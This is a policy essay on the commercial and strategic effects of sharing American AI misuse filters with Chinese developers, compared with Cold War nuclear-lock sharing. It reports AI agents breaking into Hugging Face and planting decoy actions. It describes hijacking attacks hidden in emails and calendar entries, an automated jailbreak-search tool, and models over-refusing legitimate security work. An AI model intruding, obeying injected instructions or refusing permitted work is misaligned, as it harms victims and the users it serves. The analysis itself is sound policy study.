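Mozilla estimates that open models handle about a third of all AI use but earn only 4% of the revenue. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, which tracks what its business customers spend on AI. In July, 43.5% of these businesses paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI. Only 6.1% paid for the platforms that offer open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp's figures miss companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines, and some of the 6.1%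 may use American open models.

Price explains much of the difference. Z.ai charges $0.15 per million input tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, while Fable 5 costs roughly $10 per million tokens. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore use far more of the Chinese model, which raises its share of OpenRouter's traffic without raising its share of spending.

The launch of GLM-5.3-Flash also shows that some users care little about who made a model or how well it is guarded. Z.ai first put it on OpenRouter and a similar service under the name Ox Alpha, without identifying itself. The model topped OpenRouter's rankings on its first day, according to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), even though users could not have looked up the developer's safety record. But a programmer risks much less by trying an unknown model for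 an afternoon than a hospital does by signing a contract.

Larger buyers give reasons unrelated to misuse. Nolan reports that they want lower prices, more freedom to adapt a model and more assurance that nobody will train a competing product on their data. Thomson Reuters has moved some document review from Claude to a model it built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the legal technology company Harvey has built a model on Kimi K3.

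Misuse safeguards do not necessarily drive buyers away. Anthropic has some of the strictest filters of any developer, yet it had the largest share in Ramp's data and gained more than any other company in July, the month after Fable 5 appeared. Fable 5 itself sold less well, accounting for 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money they spent. Ramp's economist blames the price. The filters may also have put off some customers, but the spending figures do not separate their effect from that of the price.

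### What a refusal costs

Studies of how users react to refusals measure the effect of safeguards more directly. A model often answers a question on one occasion and refuses nearly the same question on another, partly by chance. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched old conversation logs for such cases and compared how often users sent another message after an answer and after a refusal. He had enough data for a precise estimate for 13 combinations of model and log set. In seven, a refusal lowered the share of users who carried on by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, he found no clear effect.

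The drop was largest for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and close to zero for the newer GPT-4.1 mini. Kireyev looked only at requests that a moderation program rated at least slightly risky, and someone who ends a conversation has not necessarily stopped using the service. The study therefore supports a real but modest negative effect among people chatting with a model, and provides little evidence about companies that buy access in bulk.

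Kireyev also describes a 2025 study by Pasch, based on about 50,000 votes by people comparing two models' answers. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, while answers that refused on ethical grounds won 8%. Some of those refusals were surely right, but the voters had no reason to consider the people an answer might hurt.

The way a model refuses also affects how users react. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study, found that people reacted worst to a flat refusal and least badly to an answer that helped with part of the request. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that how many harmless requests a model refuses depends on both the type of defence and the model it protects. A filter that annoys few of Anthropic's customers might therefore annoy many of Z.ai's until engineers adjust it.

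Safeguards cause the most trouble for customers whose legitimate work resembles an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which American students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama 6.6%. The models were more likely to refuse when students explained that they had permission, perhaps because attackers often say the same. All three models are now old, but their refusals show why a security company might have chosen a less careful model.

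Newer filters still make such mistakes. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it added a stricter cyber filter that it says flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges customers for some requests that its biology filter blocks before the model has written anything, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

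Protecting outsiders can also conflict with protecting the buyer. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 for 30 days to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that governments might gain access to data kept for this kind of safety monitoring. A hospital with strict duties to protect patients' records might prefer a model whose provider keeps no data.

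Most of Z.ai's income comes from selling access to its models over the internet, and its main business there is coding. A biology filter would rarely interrupt programmers, but a cyber filter that mistook debugging for hacking would interrupt Z.ai's best customers, so the company would have more reason to leave the cyber filter off.

### The investigation at Hugging Face

The best-known case of American companies losing a user because of a safeguard arose from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the company's engineers wanted AI models to work out what had happened, which passwords and keys the agents had touched, and which actions were decoys.

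To analyse the log, the engineers had to paste large amounts of real attack code into a model. They first tried closed American models, whose safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

Weak safeguards were only one of GLM-5.2's advantages over closed models. Hugging Face could also run it privately, so neither the attackers' data nor the stolen passwords left the company. A closed model could not have offered that, even without a filter. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack, and adds that its experience is no argument against safety measures on commercial services.

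The case is also a poor guide to what Z.ai would gain or lose from an American filter. Hugging Face ran the open weights on its own computers, so Z.ai gained a famous user but probably no income. A filter on Z.ai's own service would not have affected this private copy, though stronger refusal training might have hindered its use.

### Buyers who ask for safeguards

Government purchasing could create demand for misuse safeguards, which private buyers don't ask for. Just Security proposes voluntary standards and cites a precedent for making them binding. The American standards agency published guidance on protecting sensitive government information, and defence contracts now require contractors to follow it.

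So far the cloud companies have asked for few safeguards. When Microsoft began offering DeepSeek-R1, it said it had tested the model for safety. According to Just Security, no other major provider has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model. Microsoft's documentation now says that the company has not evaluated models it does not sell directly and that it leaves evaluation to the customer. In August 2026 Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over hosting Kimi K3. Nolan's partial list of the points still in dispute includes how to divide the revenue and who may see the data, but not misuse.

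American officials have begun to use CAISI's tests as an argument against Chinese models. The former State Department official who wrote the Just Security plan cites CAISI's results on hacking requests, hijacking and political bias, and concludes that no Chinese model would come close to meeting a reasonable standard. If many buyers heeded this argument, a misuse filter could win Z.ai some customers by improving its result on hacking requests. The filter would not reduce political bias or fix another problem the official mentions, that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request touched on subjects Beijing considers sensitive.

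Z.ai's place on the Commerce Department's Entity List is a barrier unrelated to test results. The list restricts American exports to companies the department considers a threat to national security. The listing has not stopped the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf from offering Z.ai's models, but it might require Anthropic to get a licence before sending Z.ai a filter.

Z.ai tells investors that safety helps sales. In its interim results, the company calls safety "not merely a compliance cost" and says businesses decide whether to rely on a model based on confirmation by outsiders. But it means confirmation from software makers and national databases that verify the flaws GLM finds, which mostly proves that the model is good at finding flaws and doesn't show that it refuses to exploit them.

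Z.ai also limits its most sensitive cyber abilities to verified security researchers and institutions. A better filter would have commercial value here because Z.ai could sell a powerful hacking tool to banks' security teams while blocking everyone else. The company describes cybersecurity as the most advanced of its new businesses.

### GLM-5.2 and agent hijacking

If buyers care most about their own protection, a developer short of money would probably work on that first. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern, since it resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried. CAISI hid the attacks in made-up emails, calendar entries and documents that the model handled as an office assistant.

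CAISI then used an automated system that continually generated new attacks and adapted them to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. As in CAISI's misuse tests, only the American models had filters, which may partly explain why they withstood more attempts than GLM-5.2.

This result is better than Just Security suggests when it calls Chinese models in general unusually vulnerable to such attacks. It also gives less reason to fear that the United States would give away a decisive advantage by sharing hijacking defences, since Z.ai's are already fairly close to American ones.

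But CAISI found that Z.ai had published no results of its own on hijacking or misuse, although it advertised its coding scores. If customers were choosing models for their resistance to hijacking, Z.ai would have had good reason to advertise that too. Buyers may want the protection but not yet know how to compare models on it, or they may care much less about it than about price and ability.

Z.ai's account of its growth supports the second explanation. The company says every sharp rise in its revenue followed an improvement in its models' abilities. Between the start of the year and late August, it roughly doubled the average price of its internet service, and use still grew more than 40-fold. In the spring, a JP Morgan analyst said customers were paying for "quality and reliability", according to China Daily (2026). Reliability protects the buyer, but it is also hard to separate from the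 overall quality of a model.

### Techniques that protect both

Some techniques protect both buyers and outsiders, which makes them harder to share without helping the rival's sales. For example, CAISI's automated attacker generates hijacking attacks and scores each attempt. If engineers replaced that scoring with a test of whether the model had given a dangerous answer, much the same program could search for jailbreaks. A company that received the program to improve its misuse safeguards could also use it to make its agents safer for customers.

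| Safeguard | Whom it protects | Likely effect on Z.ai's sales | Could the United States share only the part that protects outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished biology filter | Outsiders | Close to none | Yes |
| Finished cyber filter | Mostly outsiders | A loss if it blocks ordinary coding, a gain if it lets Z.ai serve verified security teams | Yes, but Z.ai may not run it |
| Examples for refusal training | Mostly outsiders | A small gain if they reduce wrong refusals | Largely, by leaving out general advice on helpfulness |
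| Program that searches for attacks | Both | A gain if Z.ai uses it against hijacking | Only by running it for Z.ai and sharing the jailbreaks it finds |
| Defences against hijacking | Mostly buyers | A gain | No |

Safeguards against dangerous misuse are easiest to separate from safeguards that help sell a model when the United States hands over a finished product. For example, a filter trained to recognise questions about pathogens cannot spot a malicious instruction in a calendar entry.

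Accuracy is the one quality of a safeguard whose commercial benefit can't be separated from its safety benefit. Suppose two biology filters catch the same number of dangerous requests, but one annoys enough customers to cost Z.ai 1% of its sales and the other costs it 0.1% (both figures are invented). The second filter would help Z.ai more commercially, but Z.ai is also much more likely to keep it switched on. If the United States withheld the more accurate filter to limit Z.ai's commercial gain (G), sharing would also prevent less harm (q), and the United States would probably lose more than it gained.

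### How large the gain could be

Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and about $142 million in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier. By August its revenue was running at $1.6 billion a year, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). That is about $133 million a month, more than it earned in all of 2025. The hypothetical $6 million filter would take less than 0.4% of revenue at that rate, compared with 6% of revenue in 2025, so the company can no longer easily claim that it can't afford one.

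Suppose a shared filter raised Z.ai's sales by 10%, which is generous for a safeguard that most customers never notice. At the August rate, this would add $160 million a year in sales. Z.ai's gross margin on its internet service was 24.6% in the first half of the year, so it would keep about $39 million after paying to serve the extra customers.

In the worked example, with k at 2, the limit on G was $1.5 billion, or $150 million if the filter prevented only 5% of the harm. The extra $39 million in revenue is below both limits, while the extra $160 million would slightly exceed the lower one. If the filter prevented only 2% of the harm, sharing was not worthwhile, however little Z.ai earned. For a biology filter, G therefore matters much less than whether the filter works.

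Other Chinese companies would add little at present. DeepSeek earned $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, Nolan reports, and MiniMax earned $116.6 million in the first half of the year, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*. But if Z.ai's revenue grew fivefold again, a 10% increase in sales would bring in $800 million, or nearly $200 million after the cost of serving customers. The decision to share safeguards looks easy now, but it might be harder in a year or two unless the harm from misuse also grew.

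Revenue is a poor measure of what China would gain strategically, partly because Z.ai spends far more than it earns and investors cover the difference. The company lost 4.72 billion yuan in 2025, more than six times its revenue, according to Mo and Chen (2026). In the first half of 2026 it spent $317 million on research and development, over twice its revenue. Its stock market listing in January raised $555 million. If a better safety record made it easier to raise such sums, the gain could be larger than the effect on sales, though Z.ai would still have to find enough advanced chips to buy.

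Revenue figures also leave out people who use Chinese models without paying the developer. When Thomson Reuters moves work from Claude to a model built on Qwen, Anthropic loses business even if Alibaba earns nothing. And some of the money from Chinese models goes to American companies. Moonshot was asking the American cloud companies for up to 30% of the revenue from Kimi K3, so they would keep at least 70%.

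The most important omission is what a developer learns from its users. Z.ai says it uses its customers' real work to train its models, and that it gets feedback on real tasks from the wide use of its open models. A safeguard that attracted many more businesses could therefore help Z.ai build a more capable model, which is the gain that worries McGuire most. Defences against hijacking might attract them, because companies could trust an agent with more of their work. A biology filter is unlikely to, since most of Z.ai's customers come for help with code.

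## What the sharing of nuclear weapon locks shows

Helping a rival guard a dangerous technology would be unusual for the United States, but it has done so before. During the Cold War, American officials explained to the Soviet Union how to lock nuclear weapons against unauthorised use. Later administrations refused similar help to China and Pakistan. Supporters and opponents of sharing AI safeguards can therefore both cite precedents.

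The lock is called a permissive action link. Sanger and Broad (2007), in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms*, describe it as essentially a switch in the weapon's firing circuit. The user must enter a numeric code to start a timer for arming and detonating the weapon. Most switches disable themselves after a fixed number of wrong codes. In some weapons, this also sets off a small explosion that ruins the warhead. Designers place the switch deep inside the weapon so that a thief cannot easily bypass it.

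### What the Soviet Union learned

In the early 1960s the United States kept many nuclear weapons in Europe, some for use by allied forces. On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy decided to buy locks for every nuclear weapon under NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use it, according to The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). That December, less than two months after the Cuban missile crisis ended, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the locks in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. The speech was public, so Soviet officials could read it.

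Accounts differ on how much the United States shared with the Soviet Union. RAND says the United States shared technology, while Bucknall and colleagues say it shared basic designs. Officials told Sanger and Broad that it had shared ideas about such safeguards, but not the technologies themselves. Whichever account is right, Soviet engineers still had to build their own locks.

American officials had a selfish reason to help, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have destroyed an American city. American leaders might not have known whether the Soviet government had ordered the attack, and their retaliation could have started a war that neither government wanted. Soviet leaders also wanted control over their own officers, so both sides gained much the same protection. When the two gains are equal, the gap in Grieco's formula is zero, and even a government that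 cares a great deal about its relative position has no reason to refuse.

The lock also did not make Soviet warheads more powerful or Soviet missiles more accurate. Bucknall and colleagues add that early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. It is much harder to tell whether explaining them prevented a launch, since Soviet engineers might have thought of locks anyway.

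### The refusals to China and Pakistan

The United States has considered sharing nuclear safeguards with at least five countries. Sanger and Broad describe the four later cases.

| Country and period | What the United States did | Conditions or reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Explained the basic idea of the lock | Early locks were simple, and both sides wanted to prevent accidents |
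| France, from the early 1970s | Commented on French warhead designs | American scientists said only whether the French were on the right track |
| Russia, after the Cold War | Shared safety and security information | Both countries first declassified some information about warheads |
| China, early 1990s | Refused to share locks | Officials feared improving Chinese warheads and revealing how American systems worked |
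| Pakistan, after 1998 and again after 2001 | Refused to share locks, but later gave other help | Legal limits, and fear of teaching Pakistan too much about American weapons |

Pakistan is the hardest case for opponents of sharing, because many American nuclear experts considered its weapons among the most exposed to terrorists. These experts wanted to offer Pakistan the lock. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere replied that American law and the 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbade it. RAND also reports a fear that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over their launch. Pakistan itself suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch".

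Washington instead spent almost $100 million on training, helicopters, night-vision equipment and physical security. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* also attributes the programme's limits to American law and Pakistani sensitivities. Pakistan often refused to show where or how it used the equipment, to keep the locations of its weapons secret. A former official told Sanger and Broad that "you are never sure what you really accomplished". An American company that gave Z.ai a filter might also struggle to find out whether Z.ai ran it, although testers could at least send harmful requests to the public service.

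Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought the refusals made the world more dangerous. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he said of the lock. Lewis (2007), in *No PALs For Paks*, recalls that after Pakistan's 1999 coup a friend proposed the more modest step of declassifying basic information about the locks. The United States had done something close to this in 1962.

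In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers an explanation for the different outcomes. One country can share a simple safeguard with another just by describing the idea. A complex safeguard also requires tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts find hard to write down, so engineers from the two countries have to work together. This makes them more likely to reveal secrets, and governments will accept that risk only if the experts have already built some trust. RAND likewise credits earlier contact between experts for the success with the Soviet Union, and thinks the lack of it impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan. American and Soviet scientists had been meeting since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, a series of private gatherings on nuclear dangers.

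This explanation is plausible, but there are too few cases to distinguish it from the others. The Nonproliferation Treaty did not exist when Kennedy's officials described the locks, so later officials faced an extra legal obstacle. According to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), China and the United States began cooperating on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety after their political opening in the early 1970s. If Ding is right, contact in those fields did not create enough trust for work on weapons.

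By Ding's measure, AI starts from a better position. Bucknall and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, and that China has been the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. But the people who know most about misuse filters work at companies, and the two governments have had much less contact. Close contact can also spread AI capabilities, not only safety methods. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced a design that greatly advanced AI.

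Such contact can also lapse. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing about ten years ago, but their rivalry has since derailed official cooperation, according to NTI (2026). Experts still met there unofficially in July 2026. RAND suggests that American and Chinese AI experts keep meeting even if they share no techniques, because a future government may want to share some and will need people who know each other.

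### Locks and misuse safeguards compared

Supporters of sharing can fairly say that a misuse safeguard resembles a nuclear weapon lock, since both prevent harm that could reach the country that invented them. The two are quite different in most other ways.

| | Nuclear weapon lock | AI misuse safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| What it guards | Weapons that a government owns and keeps under guard | Products that millions of people use |
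| Whom it stops | Thieves and disobedient officers | Some of the developer's own customers |
| Why the holder might want it | It keeps the country's leaders in control | It mostly protects strangers, so the developer may not want it |
| After a theft or a download | The lock stays in the weapon and may disable it | The filter is absent, and the user can remove refusal training |
| What the recipient needs | A short explanation, for the early locks | Detailed rules and expert examples, since the general methods are public |
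| Effect on sales | None | Close to none for a biology filter, more for defences against hijacking |

The difference in motives matters most. Soviet leaders already knew that a rogue officer was dangerous, but Z.ai may need persuading to run a filter that mainly protects people who will never be its customers. The closest AI equivalent of the lock may therefore be a defence against the hijacking of AI agents, because an agent's owner wants to keep control of it. Unlike the lock, this defence also helps sell the product.

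The two also differ in how much is left to share. Anthropic has published the general method behind its filters, so Chinese developers already have roughly what Soviet engineers got in the 1960s. Amodei hopes companies will publish safety methods like this and competitors will adopt them. The Soviet case is therefore a good precedent for publishing a method, but a weaker one for handing over a trained filter and its training examples.

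The refusal to share nuclear weapon locks with China is not a good precedent against sharing AI safeguards, either. Officials feared that Chinese engineers would learn about the surrounding warhead by studying a modern lock. A biology filter reveals little about the AI model it guards. The main risk of sharing one is that attackers would use a copy to find weaknesses in Anthropic's own filter.

The American help to France suggests a way to reduce that risk. French scientists described their plans, and the Americans indicated whether the approach was promising without describing their own designs, a method the scientists called "negative guidance" or "20 questions". Z.ai's engineers could similarly describe a filter they had built, and American experts could tell them which kinds of biology question it handled badly. Each answer would reveal a little about the American rules, so the experts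 would have to limit how many they gave. But Z.ai would be running its own software, so it would not have to fear an American kill switch or backdoor.

The Soviet case shows that a state can judge a rival's safety worth improving, even when the rival is its most dangerous enemy. This is strong evidence against the view that concern for relative gains always rules out such help. The case doesn't settle whether help does any good when the recipient has little wish to use it, or whether lessons from a safeguard for a guarded weapon apply to one for a product that anyone can download.

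### Whether better safeguards lead to earlier releases

The fear about Pakistan was that a safeguard could make each weapon safer while increasing the total danger. A general who worries about theft may store a warhead separately from its missile. If a lock makes him less worried, he may keep the two together and ready to fire. Similarly, an AI developer that gets a better filter might then release a more capable model, or release it sooner.

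Recent decisions at American companies suggest that this can happen. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, then released Fable 5 with strong filters in June. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. It also delayed training its next model by six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) adds that Amodei may extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by January. A company that is waiting for better safeguards will presumably train and release models sooner if someone gives it some.

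The evidence suggests, however, that most Chinese companies barely wait for safeguards now, so better ones could not make them release models much sooner. Tech Policy Press notes that open-weight releases have continued since January 2025 despite the danger of misuse. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with weak protection against dangerous biology questions, and delayed GLM-5.3's weights by only two weeks.

DeepSeek may now be an exception. Its December policy sorts models into three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains how the tiers work:

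- If a model is less capable in an area than the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek may publish its weights after the usual safety tests.
- If it matches or beats that model but not the best closed ones, it needs further analysis, stricter precautions and the approval of an internal ethics committee.
- If it matches the best closed models, DeepSeek may publish the weights only with evidence that the remaining risk is well below the company's red lines.

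Liu cautions that nobody yet knows whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

If DeepSeek does keep them, the effect of American help would depend on the safeguard. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company must test models meant for download without the safeguards that run on its own service. An American misuse filter therefore could not help DeepSeek justify publishing a model's weights, though it might help the company offer the model on its website sooner. Filtering the training data could lead DeepSeek to release the weights sooner, but it would also remove some of the dangerous knowledge. Refusal training is the most worrying safeguard to share because it could make a model look safe in the tests, unless the testers removed it first, and attackers could then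 strip it from the published weights.

An earlier release is not always worse than a later one, because the model may be much better guarded. Suppose that a model without a filter would cause $100 million of harm, and that a shared filter would prevent 90% of it. If the developer would have released the model anyway, sharing the filter prevents $90 million of harm. If the developer would otherwise have kept the model private, but releases it because of the filter, sharing causes $10 million of harm. Sharing therefore reduces the expected harm as long as the chance of a release without the filter is above 10%. If the filter prevented only 60% of the harm, that chance would have to be above 40%. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that the developer keeps the weights private, so that users cannot avoid the filter.)

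Z.ai is likely to release models without better safeguards, so even a mediocre filter would probably do more good than harm. Sharing a filter is riskiest with a company that would otherwise not release its model to the public, particularly if the company overestimates how well the filter works.

One company's release can also affect another's. If a borrowed safeguard encouraged Moonshot to publish the weights of a more capable model, DeepSeek's lowest tier would include models slightly weaker than Moonshot's. DeepSeek could then publish such a model under looser rules than before, even without receiving a safeguard itself.
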